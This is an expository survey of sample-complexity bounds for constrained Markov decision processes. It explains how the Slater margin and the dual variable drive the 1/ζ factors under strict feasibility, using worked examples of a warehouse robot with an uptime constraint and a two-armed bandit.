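# Lower bounds on inverse-slack dependence in constrained reinforcement learning

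## Constrained decision problems and the Slater margin

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models sequential decisions in which an agent collects as much reward as it can while a second running total must reach a set threshold. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) describes a more general form with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies can do. CMDPs suit problems where a single score does not capture what people want from a system. For example, the operator of a wireless sensor network wants the highest bitrate that a limit on average power consumption allows (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*).

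In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know beforehand how its actions change the world, so it has to learn from data. For the constrained version, theorists have proved many guarantees on how much data an algorithm needs to return a policy that is close to the best and satisfies the constraint. In many of these guarantees, the amount of data grows like 1/ζ or 1/ζ², where ζ is the Slater margin, a measure of how much room the constraint leaves. When the constraint is tight, ζ is close to zero and the guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. Learning under tight constraints may be that hard for any algorithm, or the factor may come from a wasteful algorithm or a loose proof, in which case a better one would remove it.

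### A robot with an uptime requirement

The definitions here follow Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, the paper against which several later authors measure their own bounds. A CMDP has S states and A actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s, a) and a constraint reward c(s, a), both between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). A policy π is a rule for picking actions, possibly at random, given the current state. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives whatever happens t steps ahead the weight γ^t. Each policy then has a reward value and a constraint value, which are its expected discounted totals:

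V_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

V_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

To solve the CMDP is to find the policy with the largest V_r(π) among those with V_c(π) ≥ b, where b is the threshold.

An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This number, the effective horizon H, is roughly how many steps ahead still matter, and it is also the largest value that V_r or V_c can take. H is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

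Suppose a warehouse robot is either working or broken. While it works, it can move fast, which earns a reward of 1 per step, or slowly, which earns 0.2. Moving slowly never breaks it, but each fast step breaks it permanently with probability 1/9. The constraint reward is 1 per step while the robot works and 0 after it breaks, so V_c is discounted uptime. Let γ = 0.9. Always moving slowly gives a discounted uptime of 10 and a discounted reward of 2, while always moving fast gives 5 for both. The owner requires a discounted uptime of at least b = 8.

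Some papers write the constraint as a cap on harm. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives each action a safety cost and requires the expected total cost to be at most b. This is the same problem with the sign flipped, just as an uptime of at least 8 out of 10 is a downtime of at most 2.

### Occupancy measures, and why the best policy may randomize

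V_r and V_c are complicated functions of the policy, because changing the action in one state alters how often the agent visits all the others. The standard solution is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure instead of its action probabilities. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Both values are linear in μ, since V_r is the sum of μ(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions, and V_c is the sum of μ(s, a)c(s, a).

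Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits to a state have to balance the arrivals:

Σ_a μ(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′, a′) μ(s′, a′), for every state s,

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. These conditions are linear too, so a CMDP with known transition probabilities is a linear program: maximize one linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities. The solution gives back a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a)/Σ_{a′} μ(s, a′). If the total for a state is zero, the agent never gets there and any action will do, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out.

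For the robot, let x be the discounted number of fast steps and y the discounted number of slow ones. The balance condition for the working state is x + y = 1 + 0.9(y + (8/9)x), which simplifies to 2x + y = 10. Uptime is therefore x + y = 10 − x, and reward is x + 0.2y = 2 + 0.6x. Each extra fast step reduces uptime by one step and adds 0.6 to the reward, so the best policy uses the whole allowance, with x = 2, y = 6 and a reward of 3.2. This policy moves fast with probability 2/8 = 1/4 at every step.

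No fixed choice of speed does as well, because always moving fast breaks the constraint and always moving slowly earns only 2. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, some deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) is optimal. An algorithm can find it by backward induction, working from the last step to the first and choosing the best action in each state. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, note that this method fails once there is a constraint, since an optimal deterministic policy may not exist, and they use the linear program instead.

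The occupancy measures form a convex and compact set, a property that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call essential to the analysis of CMDPs. The corners of this set correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective always attains its maximum at a corner. Adding a constraint cuts the set and creates new corners, each on an edge between two old ones. The optimum may be at one of these new corners, where it is a mixture of two deterministic policies. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, use such mixtures. Their agent draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever, and an optimal mixture never needs more than two policies.

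The robot's owner could do the same, telling the robot with probability 0.4 to always move fast and with probability 0.6 to always move slowly. Expected uptime is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8, and expected reward is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, as before. This policy satisfies the constraint, but with probability 0.4 the owner gets a robot whose expected uptime is 5. The constraint in a CMDP applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it exactly while many individual runs fall well short.

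### The Slater margin

The Slater margin is the largest amount by which any policy can exceed the threshold:

ζ = max_π V_c(π) − b

For the robot, the policy with the most uptime always moves slowly, so ζ = 10 − 8 = 2. If the owner raises the requirement to 9.9, the margin falls to 0.1. At 10 the margin is zero and only the slow policy qualifies, and above 10 no policy does. The Slater margin is named after Slater's condition in convex optimization, which requires that some point satisfy the inequalities strictly. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) assumes a condition of this kind and writes φ for the margin.

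Vaswani and colleagues describe ζ as a measure of the size of the feasible region, the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. In the robot example, the permitted number of fast steps ranges from 0 to 10 − b, and ζ is exactly the length of that range, 10 − b.

The margin ζ is the slack of the most cautious policy available, which may earn little reward. It is not the slack of the optimal policy. The robot's optimal policy, for example, has no slack, since its uptime is exactly 8. The definition of ζ does not involve rewards, but the harm a small margin does depends a good deal on how much reward is at stake near the boundary.

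The learner does not need to know ζ in advance. Vaswani and colleagues give a procedure that estimates it to within a factor of two from roughly SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples. The number of samples also grows as the margin shrinks, but it does not depend on how close to optimal the final policy must be.

### What the learner has to achieve

With known transition probabilities, the linear program solves the problem and the size of ζ hardly matters. The problem is harder when the learner has to estimate them. Most of the sharpest results assume a generative model, a simulator that returns an independent sample of the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. For the robot, the learner could query "working, fast" a thousand times and count the breakdowns. Such simulators exist for some tasks. Liu, Yang and Vaswani mention Atari games, where the simulator is the task itself, and the CARLA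 driving simulator, which is a substitute for real roads. But theorists make the assumption mainly because it removes the problem of exploration, or how to reach informative states, and leaves the statistical question of how much data a good policy requires. The sample complexity is the number of queries. Theorists usually treat r and c as known, because learning them is easier than learning the transitions.

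Two standards of success are in common use. Write V* for the reward value of the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

- Relaxed feasibility: the returned policy π has V_r(π) ≥ V* − ε and V_c(π) ≥ b − ε.
- Strict feasibility: the returned policy π has V_r(π) ≥ V* − ε and V_c(π) ≥ b.

Relaxed and strict feasibility use the same reward tolerance ε and the same benchmark V*, and differ only in how they treat the constraint. With ε = 0.1, the robot passes the relaxed test if its probability of moving fast is between about 22.4% and 26.6%, and the strict test if it is between about 22.4% and 25%. The ideal policy, at 25%, is inside the relaxed range but at the edge of the strict one. A learner that optimizes against its own estimate of the breakdown rate will overshoot 25% about half the time, and even a slight overshoot, which the relaxed test allows, fails the strict test.

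Because the samples are random, no learner can be certain of success. Vaswani and colleagues call an algorithm (ε, δ)-sound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy that meets the strict standard. The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. However, with probability up to δ the returned policy may violate the constraint by any amount, and even when the learner succeeds, the policy satisfies the constraint only in expectation.

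### Upper bounds, lower bounds and a factor that went away

An upper bound of N on sample complexity means that a particular algorithm succeeds on every problem in a class with at most N samples. A minimax lower bound of N means that every algorithm needs at least N samples on some problem in the class, which may depend on the algorithm. When the two bounds agree up to constant and logarithmic factors, N measures the difficulty of the class up to those factors.

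An upper bound that contains 1/ζ is not evidence that this dependence is necessary. Bai and colleagues mainly aimed for zero violation, but they also analysed the easier task in which the policy may miss each constraint by ε. For a single constraint and ignoring logarithms, their bound for that task is SA/((1−γ)²φ²ε²), which still contains the square of the margin φ. Vaswani and colleagues then proved a bound for the same relaxed task that does not depend on the margin, so the factor in the earlier bound came from the method.

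The bound's dependence on 1/φ appears to come from the range over which the algorithm of Bai and colleagues searches for the dual variable, the rate at which the best achievable reward falls as the constraint tightens. The search runs up to 4/φ so that it covers every problem. For the robot, the true rate is 0.6, since each step of required uptime reduces the best achievable reward by 0.6. The margin φ, as a fraction of the largest possible uptime, is 0.2, so the search would extend to 20. The range has to cover problems with much higher rates, and its width enters the bound for every problem.

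Any lower bound for ordinary Markov decision processes also holds for constrained ones, because adding a constraint that every policy satisfies changes nothing. According to Vaswani and colleagues, these were the only lower bounds that existed with a generative model before 2022. They do not contain ζ, but they come from problems without a meaningful constraint, so they do not show that a small margin is harmless. Showing that ζ matters requires constructing problems with a small margin and proving that every algorithm needs many samples on at least one of them. Vaswani and colleagues did this for strict feasibility. Their result covers the worst case, for discount factors close to 1 and small ε, and does not determine how many samples a particular problem such as the robot would take.

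### Raw and normalized units

Comparing these bounds takes some care, because authors measure returns on different scales. With rewards between 0 and 1, discounted returns lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and Vaswani and colleagues leave them that way. Bai and colleagues multiply every return by 1−γ, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The error and the margin shrink by the same factor:

ε_n = (1−γ)ε and ζ_n = (1−γ)ζ

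Here ζ_n is the normalized margin. For the robot, ζ = 2 and ζ_n = 0.2.

In raw units, and leaving out logarithms, the best rates with a generative model are SA/((1−γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility and SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. Read off the page, strict feasibility seems to carry two separate penalties, one for the margin and one for the horizon. Substituting ε = ε_n/(1−γ) in the relaxed rate gives

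SA/((1−γ)³ε²) = SA(1−γ)²/((1−γ)³ε_n²) = SA/((1−γ)ε_n²)

and substituting for both ε and ζ in the strict rate gives

SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) = SA(1−γ)⁴/((1−γ)⁵ε_n²ζ_n²) = SA/((1−γ)ε_n²ζ_n²)

The extra horizon factors disappear, and the rates differ by exactly 1/ζ_n². The horizon penalty came only from the units used to measure the margin. A raw margin of 1 is large when returns go up to 2 but small when they go up to 100.

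The same ratio appears in other settings. Liu, Li and Yang study episodes of H steps, with returns between 0 and H. Their bounds are SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, a ratio of (H/ζ)². Wei and colleagues use the long-run average per step, which already lies between 0 and 1, so their two rates differ by 1/ζ² without conversion.

With γ = 0.99, a raw margin of 50 is a normalized margin of 0.5, and the strict rate is only 4 times the relaxed one. The factor rises to 100 for a raw margin of 10 and to 10,000 for a raw margin of 1. Requiring exact satisfaction therefore adds little difficulty when the normalized margin is large, and the dispute about 1/ζ concerns problems where even the most cautious policy barely clears the threshold.

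Mixed units can also make the weaker of two results look like the stronger one. For strict feasibility Bai and colleagues report SA/((1−γ)²φ²ε²), and the second power of 1/(1−γ) looks far better than the fifth power in Vaswani and colleagues. But φ and ε are normalized there. In raw units the bound becomes SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²), which is worse by one factor of the horizon. (For the relaxed bound of Bai and colleagues, Vaswani and colleagues print a fourth power after conversion. That rescales the error but not the margin, and rescaling both gives the sixth power again.)

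### What counts as satisfying the constraint

The central question is when a guarantee has to get worse as ζ shrinks, whatever the algorithm, and when a better algorithm or proof would remove the dependence. The 1/ζ dependence is avoidable under some meanings of "satisfying the constraint" and unavoidable under others. The requirement can be that the final policy comes within ε of the threshold, or that it reaches the threshold exactly, in expectation. For a system that learns while it operates, the requirement may instead be to limit the total violation over the whole of learning, or to keep every policy along the way safe, including the early ones chosen with almost no knowledge.

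## Why a small margin turns constraint errors into reward losses

A learner that must satisfy the constraint exactly has to aim above the threshold by about as much as its estimates might be wrong, because an estimate that is slightly too high can make a policy that violates the constraint appear to satisfy it. Aiming higher reduces reward at a rate given by the dual variable λ*. When the Slater margin ζ is small, λ* can be as large as H/ζ, where H is the largest possible return. The 1/ζ factors in this literature come mostly from that bound, either because errors actually reduce reward by that much or because an algorithm must be designed to handle that possibility.

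### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian removes the constraint and instead pays the agent for constraint value:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(V_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

L adds λ for every unit by which a policy exceeds the threshold and subtracts λ for every unit by which it falls short. For a fixed λ, maximizing L means solving an ordinary Markov decision process with per-step reward r + λc, so standard methods for unconstrained problems apply.

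Let D(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy reaches for a given λ. It is never below V*, the reward of the best policy π* that satisfies the constraint, because V_c(π*) ≥ b and so L(π*, λ) ≥ V*. The dual variable λ* is the value of λ that makes D(λ) as small as possible. In a CMDP the minimum equals V* exactly:

V* = max_π [V_r(π) + λ*(V_c(π) − b)]

This property is strong duality, which Vaswani and colleagues derive from the linear program over occupancy measures, where both the reward and the constraint are linear.

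For the warehouse robot, a policy with x discounted fast steps has a reward of 2 + 0.6x and an uptime of 10 − x. With the threshold at 8, the Lagrangian is

L = 2 + 0.6x + λ(2 − x) = 2 + 2λ + (0.6 − λ)x

where x runs from 0 to 5. If λ is below 0.6, the best choice is to always move fast, which gives D(λ) = 5 − 3λ. If λ is above 0.6, the best choice is to always move slowly, which gives D(λ) = 2 + 2λ. The two lines cross at λ* = 0.6, where D is 3.2, the same optimal reward as before. At exactly 0.6 every policy has the same Lagrangian, so maximizing L doesn't single out the right mixture of fast and slow. Algorithms of this kind get the mixture by changing λ over many rounds and averaging the policies they find along the way.

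### How large the dual variable can be

Let π_c be the safest policy, the one with the largest constraint value, so that V_c(π_c) = b + ζ. By strong duality V* is the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ*, so it is at least the value at π_c:

V* ≥ V_r(π_c) + λ*ζ

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (V* − V_r(π_c))/ζ ≤ H/ζ

where the last step holds because reward values lie between 0 and H. In normalized units the cruder bound is 1/ζ_n.

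The argument comes from convex optimization. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) used it for CMDPs, and *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) credits it to a 2017 textbook by Beck. Vaswani and colleagues keep only the range of the rewards in the bound's numerator. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) states a sharper version, with the difference between the two policies' rewards in the numerator. The choice of numerator matters a good deal for individual problems. For the robot, the sharper bound is (3.2 − 2)/2 = 0.6, which is exactly λ*, while H/ζ is 5. If the owner raises the threshold to 9.9, H/ζ rises to 100, but λ* stays at 0.6.

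Let v(b) be the best reward achievable at threshold b. This curve is concave, so its downward slope never gets shallower as b rises. (An equal mix of the best policies for two thresholds meets the threshold halfway between them and earns the average of their rewards, so the curve can't sag below a straight line between two of its points.) The dual variable λ* is the steepness of the curve at b. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* takes this fact from convex optimization and states it in terms of subgradients, which also cover corners where the steepness jumps. Between b and b + ζ the curve drops by at most V* − V_r(π_c), so its average steepness there is at most (V* − V_r(π_c))/ζ. The steepness at b can't exceed the average steepness, so λ* is large only if the reward drops a lot over a small increase in the threshold. The robot's curve is a straight line with a slope of −0.6,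 and raising the threshold shortens the remaining line without changing its slope.

The same proof covers several constraints. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) includes a lemma showing that if one policy clears every threshold by at least φ, the dual variables, one per constraint, sum to at most 1/φ in normalized units. This condition is stronger than having a margin of φ on each constraint separately, since different policies may clear two thresholds comfortably while no single policy clears both by much.

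### The bound as a setting in algorithms

Primal-dual algorithms search for λ* by raising λ when the current policy violates the constraint and lowering it when the policy satisfies the constraint with slack. They keep λ between 0 and a cap U, which must be larger than λ*. With a cap of 0.5, for example, the robot would always move fast, because the extra reward outweighs the penalty for lost uptime at every permitted λ, and its uptime would stay at 5 however long the algorithm ran.

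Since the algorithm doesn't know λ*, designers set the cap U from the bound H/ζ. Bai and colleagues' search range was such a cap. In Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm, the number of updates grows with U². With a generative model, the extra updates only add computation, because every update reuses the same samples. An online learner also needs more interaction with the environment, because each update follows a new round of it.

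*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies online learning when the agent must also discover a compact description of its states and actions. It caps the dual variable at 2H/ζ. The allowance for estimation error in the combined reward r + λc is proportional to 1 + λ, so it can grow with the cap. The bounds on regret (the total reward lost during learning compared with always playing the best policy that satisfies the constraint) and on total violation both contain 1/ζ. The paper notes that nobody has proved a matching lower bound for this setting, so the 1/ζ factor may come from the method.

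### What it costs to move the threshold

The 1/ζ that comes from aiming above the threshold is harder to remove. Suppose the learner has estimated the transition probabilities, and its estimate of each relevant policy's constraint value is within Δ of the truth. To be sure that a policy's true value is at least b, the learner has to require an estimated value of at least b + Δ. But the best policy π* may have a true value of exactly b and an estimated value as low as b − Δ. The learner would then accept π* only if the threshold were 2Δ lower. The loss from caution is therefore at most the gap, in the estimated model, between the best rewards at thresholds b − Δ and b + Δ.

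The sensitivity lemma of Vaswani and colleagues bounds this gap by 2Δλ*, where λ* is the dual variable of the tighter problem. To prove it, let π̃ be the best policy at threshold b − Δ. Strong duality for the tighter problem gives

v(b + Δ) = max_π [V_r(π) + λ*(V_c(π) − b − Δ)]

≥ V_r(π̃) + λ*(V_c(π̃) − b − Δ)

≥ v(b − Δ) − 2Δλ*

The first inequality holds because π̃ is one of the policies over which the maximum is taken, and the second because V_c(π̃) ≥ b − Δ. *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, an earlier paper in *Annals of Operations Research*, uses a general linear program to study how the optimum of a CMDP responds to changes in its parameters.

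The lemma has to use the dual variable of the tighter problem because the curve v is steepest at that end. The tighter problem also has less margin than the original, and estimation error can reduce the margin further. Vaswani and colleagues require Δ to be below ζ/2 and the estimate for the safest policy to be accurate to within ζ/2 − Δ. At least half of the margin then remains, so λ* is at most about 2H/ζ (slightly more in their paper, because they add small random amounts to the rewards for technical reasons). The reward loss is then at most about 4ΔH/ζ, and to keep it below ε the learner needs

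Δ ≤ εζ/(4H)

An unconstrained learner needs value estimates accurate to about ε, and the constrained learner needs them to be more accurate by a factor of order H/ζ. Statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so the constrained learner needs (H/ζ)² times as many samples, or 1/ζ_n² times in normalized units. This is the ratio between the strict and relaxed rates in the previous section.

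Wei and colleagues apply the same lemma to long-run averages, where H drops out. They move the threshold by at most 6εζ/128 and bound the dual variable by 3/ζ. The loss is at most the product of these bounds, 18ε/128 or about 0.14ε, which does not depend on the margin ζ. But moving the threshold by so little is safe only when the estimates are accurate to a fraction of εζ, so a smaller margin requires more accurate estimates.

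Liu and colleagues prove a theorem for linear CMDPs that covers both relaxed and strict constraint satisfaction. Their algorithm uses subroutines to collect samples, find a good policy for a given reward, and estimate a policy's constraint value. The larger of the error bounds for the last two is f. With the constraint threshold lowered by 2f, the algorithm returns a policy that loses at most 4f in reward and misses the constraint by at most 6f. With the threshold raised by 4f and every other setting unchanged, the policy satisfies the constraint, but the bound on the reward loss becomes 16fH/ζ. For H = 10, ζ = 0.5 and f = 0.01, the bound on the loss rises from 0.04 to 3.2, though the actual losses may be smaller.

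### Two arms

Vaswani and colleagues give an example of this loss that can be solved by hand. It is a bandit, a decision problem without states in which the learner chooses between options called arms. Arm 1 has average reward H and average constraint value b − ζ. Arm 2 has average reward 0 and average constraint value b + ζ. Always choosing arm 2 is the safest policy, so the Slater margin is ζ.

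If the learner plays arm 2 with probability p, its expected reward is H(1 − p) and its expected constraint value is

(1 − p)(b − ζ) + p(b + ζ) = b + (2p − 1)ζ

This reaches b when p is at least 1/2. The best policy plays the arms equally often and earns H/2. Raising the threshold by a small amount τ would require increasing the probability of arm 2 by τ/(2ζ), which would reduce the reward by Hτ/(2ζ), so λ* = H/(2ζ). The sharper bound on the dual variable, (H/2 − 0)/ζ, equals this value, so it cannot be improved in general.

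Now suppose the learner knows everything exactly except the constraint value of arm 2, which it underestimates by ε′. It believes that a mixture has a constraint value of

(1 − p)(b − ζ) + p(b + ζ − ε′) = b − ζ + p(2ζ − ε′)

To bring this up to b it has to play arm 2 with probability ζ/(2ζ − ε′), which is more than half. The reward it loses is

H(ζ/(2ζ − ε′) − 1/2) = Hε′/(2(2ζ − ε′)) ≈ Hε′/(4ζ)

The approximation holds when ε′ is small compared with ζ. The same approximation follows from the dual variable. The equal mixture plays arm 2 half the time, so it appears to fall short of the constraint by ε′/2, and closing a shortfall reduces the reward by H/(2ζ) per unit.

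Let H = 10, ζ = 0.5 and ε′ = 0.1. The learner plays arm 2 with probability 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and earns 4.444 instead of 5. The exact loss is 0.556, more than five times the error of 0.1 in one constraint value. The approximation gives a loss of 0.5.

With a margin of 0.05, the same error leads the learner to estimate the constraint value of arm 2 as b − 0.05 and conclude that no policy satisfies the constraint. The exact loss depends on ε′ and ζ only through their ratio, so the learner has to reduce its error to 0.01 to get back to a loss of 0.556. This tenfold reduction in error takes a hundred times as many samples.

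| Margin ζ | Error ε′ | Probability of arm 2 | Reward lost | Samples, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | No mixture appears to satisfy the constraint | – | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.833 | 3.33 | about 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 100 |

If ζ is again 0.5 and the learner instead overestimates arm 2 by 0.1, it plays arm 2 with probability 0.5/1.1, or about 0.455, and earns 5.45, which is more than the constraint allows. Its true constraint value is about 0.045 below the threshold, a small violation that strict feasibility rules out.

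A learner that knows only that its estimate is within 0.1 of the truth has to allow for the estimate being 0.1 too high, so it subtracts 0.1 before it optimizes. If the estimate was already 0.1 too low, the learner treats arm 2 as having a constraint value of b + 0.3, plays that arm with probability 0.625, and loses 1.25. The error and the correction add up, which explains the factor of 2 in the sensitivity lemma.

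### What the example assumes

The size of the loss depends on several features of the example, and problems that lack any of them can be much easier:

- The safest policy earns much less than the best one. If arm 2 had a reward of 9 instead of 0, playing it too often would cost 0.056 instead of 0.556.
- The constraint binds, meaning that it rules out the policy the learner would otherwise choose. If arm 1 cleared the threshold on its own, the learner would always play it, λ* would be zero, and a small error about arm 2 would do no harm.
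- The learner may not violate the constraint at all. With ε′ = 0.1 the equal mixture appears to fall short by only 0.05, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.05 could play it anyway and lose nothing.

The example also doesn't prove a lower bound. It shows only that one procedure, which plugs its estimates into the constraint and then optimizes, loses reward when an estimate is off. A learner that always played the arms equally often would solve this problem without any samples. But in a very similar problem, where the true constraint value of arm 2 is b + 0.4, it would violate the constraint by 0.05. A proof that covers every algorithm needs a family of problems that are hard to tell apart but have different good policies. Vaswani and colleagues construct such a family for CMDPs.

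## What the best algorithms achieve under relaxed and strict feasibility

Vaswani and colleagues proved the best known rates for both relaxed and strict feasibility with a single algorithm. Under relaxed feasibility, where the learner may miss the constraint by ε, the algorithm lowers the constraint threshold slightly before it optimizes. Under strict feasibility, where the learner has to satisfy the constraint exactly, the algorithm raises the threshold by a much smaller amount. Only the strict version needs more samples when the Slater margin ζ is small.

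### The algorithm

The algorithm is model-based, which means that it first estimates the transition probabilities and then plans as if the estimates were correct.

1. Query the generative model N times for every state and action, which takes SAN queries. The estimated probability of moving from s to s′ under action a is the fraction of those N samples that landed in s′.
2. Add to each reward r(s, a) an independent random number between 0 and a small ω.
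3. Replace the threshold b with a new threshold b′. The estimated transitions, the perturbed rewards and b′ together define an empirical CMDP.
4. Start with λ₀ = 0 and repeat the following T times. Find the best policy π_t for the ordinary decision problem with reward r + λ_t c. Then compute λ_t − η(V̂_c(π_t) − b′), where V̂ is a value in the estimated model and η is a step size. Move the result to the nearest point between 0 and a cap U, round it to the nearest multiple of a small ε₁, and call it λ_{t+1}.
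5. Return the mixture of the T policies, which draws one of them with equal probability at the start and follows it from then on.

All the sampling happens in the first step. The fourth is pure computation on a fixed model, and any standard planner can find π_t.

Suppose the warehouse robot's learner happens to estimate the breakdown probability exactly, with no perturbation. With b′ = 8, λ* is 0.6. The planner picks the fast policy when λ is below 0.6 and the slow policy when it is above. The fast policy's uptime of 5 raises λ by 3η, and the slow policy's uptime of 10 lowers it by 2η. With η = 0.08, λ starts at 0, rises to 0.24 and 0.48, and then cycles through 0.72, 0.56, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.48. Each cycle contains two fast policies and three slow ones, so the mixture approaches 40% fast, which is optimal. After 100 iterations, the mixture contains 42 fast policies and its uptime is 7.9. After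 1,000 iterations, its uptime is 7.99.

The proof that this works in general is short. Let π̂* be the best policy in the empirical CMDP. Since π_t is the best policy for the combined reward r + λ_t c, π̂* can't do better on that reward, and so

V̂_r(π̂*) − V̂_r(π_t) ≤ λ_t(V̂_c(π_t) − b′)

The update of λ is gradient descent. A standard argument shows that the sequence of λ_t does nearly as well on average as any fixed λ between 0 and U. Apart from a rounding error, the mixture π̄ therefore satisfies

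V̂_r(π̂*) − V̂_r(π̄) + λ(b′ − V̂_c(π̄)) ≤ UH/√T, for every λ from 0 to U,

where H = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. Setting λ = 0 shows that the mixture loses at most UH/√T in reward. Setting λ = U limits the violation. If the mixture misses b′ by v, it can earn at most λ*v more than π̂*, but the inequality charges it Uv, so (U − λ*)v is at most UH/√T. This is why the cap has to be clearly larger than λ*. With a cap of twice λ*, the violation is at most 2H/√T.

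### Judging policies on the data that selected them

So far the guarantee covers only the estimated model. For a policy fixed in advance, the error in its estimated value is of order √(H³/N). The error at each step is proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value, and over a whole run those variances add up to the variance of the total return, which is at most H². The standard deviation therefore can't be large at every step, so this bound requires a factor of H fewer samples than the cruder √(H⁴/N), which allows an error of about H/√N at each of about H steps.

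The planner picked the policies π_t because they looked good on these particular samples, and an error in a policy's favor makes the planner more likely to pick it. One remedy is to prove an error bound that holds for all A^S deterministic policies at once. This multiplies N by the logarithm of that number, S log A, so the total grows with S²A instead of SA.

Vaswani and colleagues avoid the extra S with a technique from *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020). For each state s and action a, the proof alters the estimated model by replacing the transitions from s under a with a loop back to s that earns some reward u. The altered model doesn't use the samples from s and a, so its best policy can't depend on them. For one particular u, this policy is also the best one in the original estimated model. That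 u isn't known in advance, but a fine grid of values contains one close to it. The nearby value gives the same best policy if the best action in every state beats the second best by a clear gap, and the random perturbation of the rewards creates such a gap with high probability. The proof then has to cover only one policy per grid point for each state and action, and the number of grid points affects N only logarithmically.

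With a constraint, the choice of policy also depends on the data through λ_t. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives this as the reason for rounding λ. Rounding restricts λ to multiples of ε₁ between 0 and U, so the proof has to cover only finitely many ordinary decision problems.

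The proof also bounds the error of each π_t separately for r and for c. These are at most about 1, whereas the combined reward r + λc can be as large as 1 + U. As a result, U appears in N only inside a logarithm, whereas an error bound proportional to the combined reward would give N a factor of U². With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 70 under relaxed feasibility. Making U a thousand times larger adds 14 to it, so N grows by a fifth instead of a millionfold.

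### Relaxed feasibility: lowering the threshold

A learner that is allowed to miss the constraint by up to ε sets b′ = b − 3ε/8. The mixture may fall short of b′ by up to another ε/4 in the estimated model, because the algorithm stops after finitely many iterations. The mixture's estimated constraint value may also be up to 3ε/8 too high. These three amounts add up to ε, so the total violation stays within the allowed limit.

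Lowering the threshold to b′ = b − 3ε/8 also keeps the best policy π* in the set the planner chooses from. The true constraint value of π* is at least b, so its estimated value is at least b′. The planner therefore loses reward only through four errors, each at most ε/4 and none involving λ*. They come from the perturbation, the unfinished optimization, and the reward estimates for π* and the mixture.

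The algorithm still needs a cap U larger than the dual variable of the empirical problem. Lowering the threshold gives the safest policy at least 3ε/8 of room, even if ζ is zero. The proof requires an estimate for that policy accurate enough to leave at least half of that room. The dual variable is then at most about 16H/(3ε), and the algorithm uses a cap of 6.4H/ε, neither of which depends on ζ.

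In the two-armed problem from the previous section, the dual variable is H/(2ζ), which grows without limit as ζ shrinks. If the learner lowers the threshold by less than ζ, say by τ, it still has to mix the arms and the dual variable stays at H/(2ζ), which is less than H/(2τ). If τ is at least ζ, arm 1 satisfies the new constraint on its own and the dual variable is zero. The reward can change steeply only over a short range of thresholds, so lowering the threshold by τ moves it past any stretch where the slope is steeper than H/(2τ).

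The value errors, of order √(H³/N), have to stay below a fixed fraction of ε. This takes N of order H³/ε², and with SA pairs of states and actions the total is

SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

up to logarithms. Unconstrained problems already require this many samples, so no algorithm can improve on the rate. It also holds when the margin is zero. If the robot's owner requires an uptime of 10, which only the slow policy achieves, the bound on the number of samples is the same as for a requirement of 8.

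The constants are very large. For the problem above with 100 states and 10 actions, the proof requires about 32 billion queries per state-action pair. The bound is useful for understanding how the number of samples scales, but not for deciding how many to collect in a real project.

### Strict feasibility: raising the threshold

To satisfy the constraint exactly, the learner sets b′ = b + Δ, with Δ = εζ/(40H). (The theorem statement has 20 instead of 40, but the proof uses 40.) The mixture's constraint value in the estimated model may fall short of b′ by up to Δ/5, and this estimate may exceed the true value by up to 4Δ/5, so the true value is still at least b.

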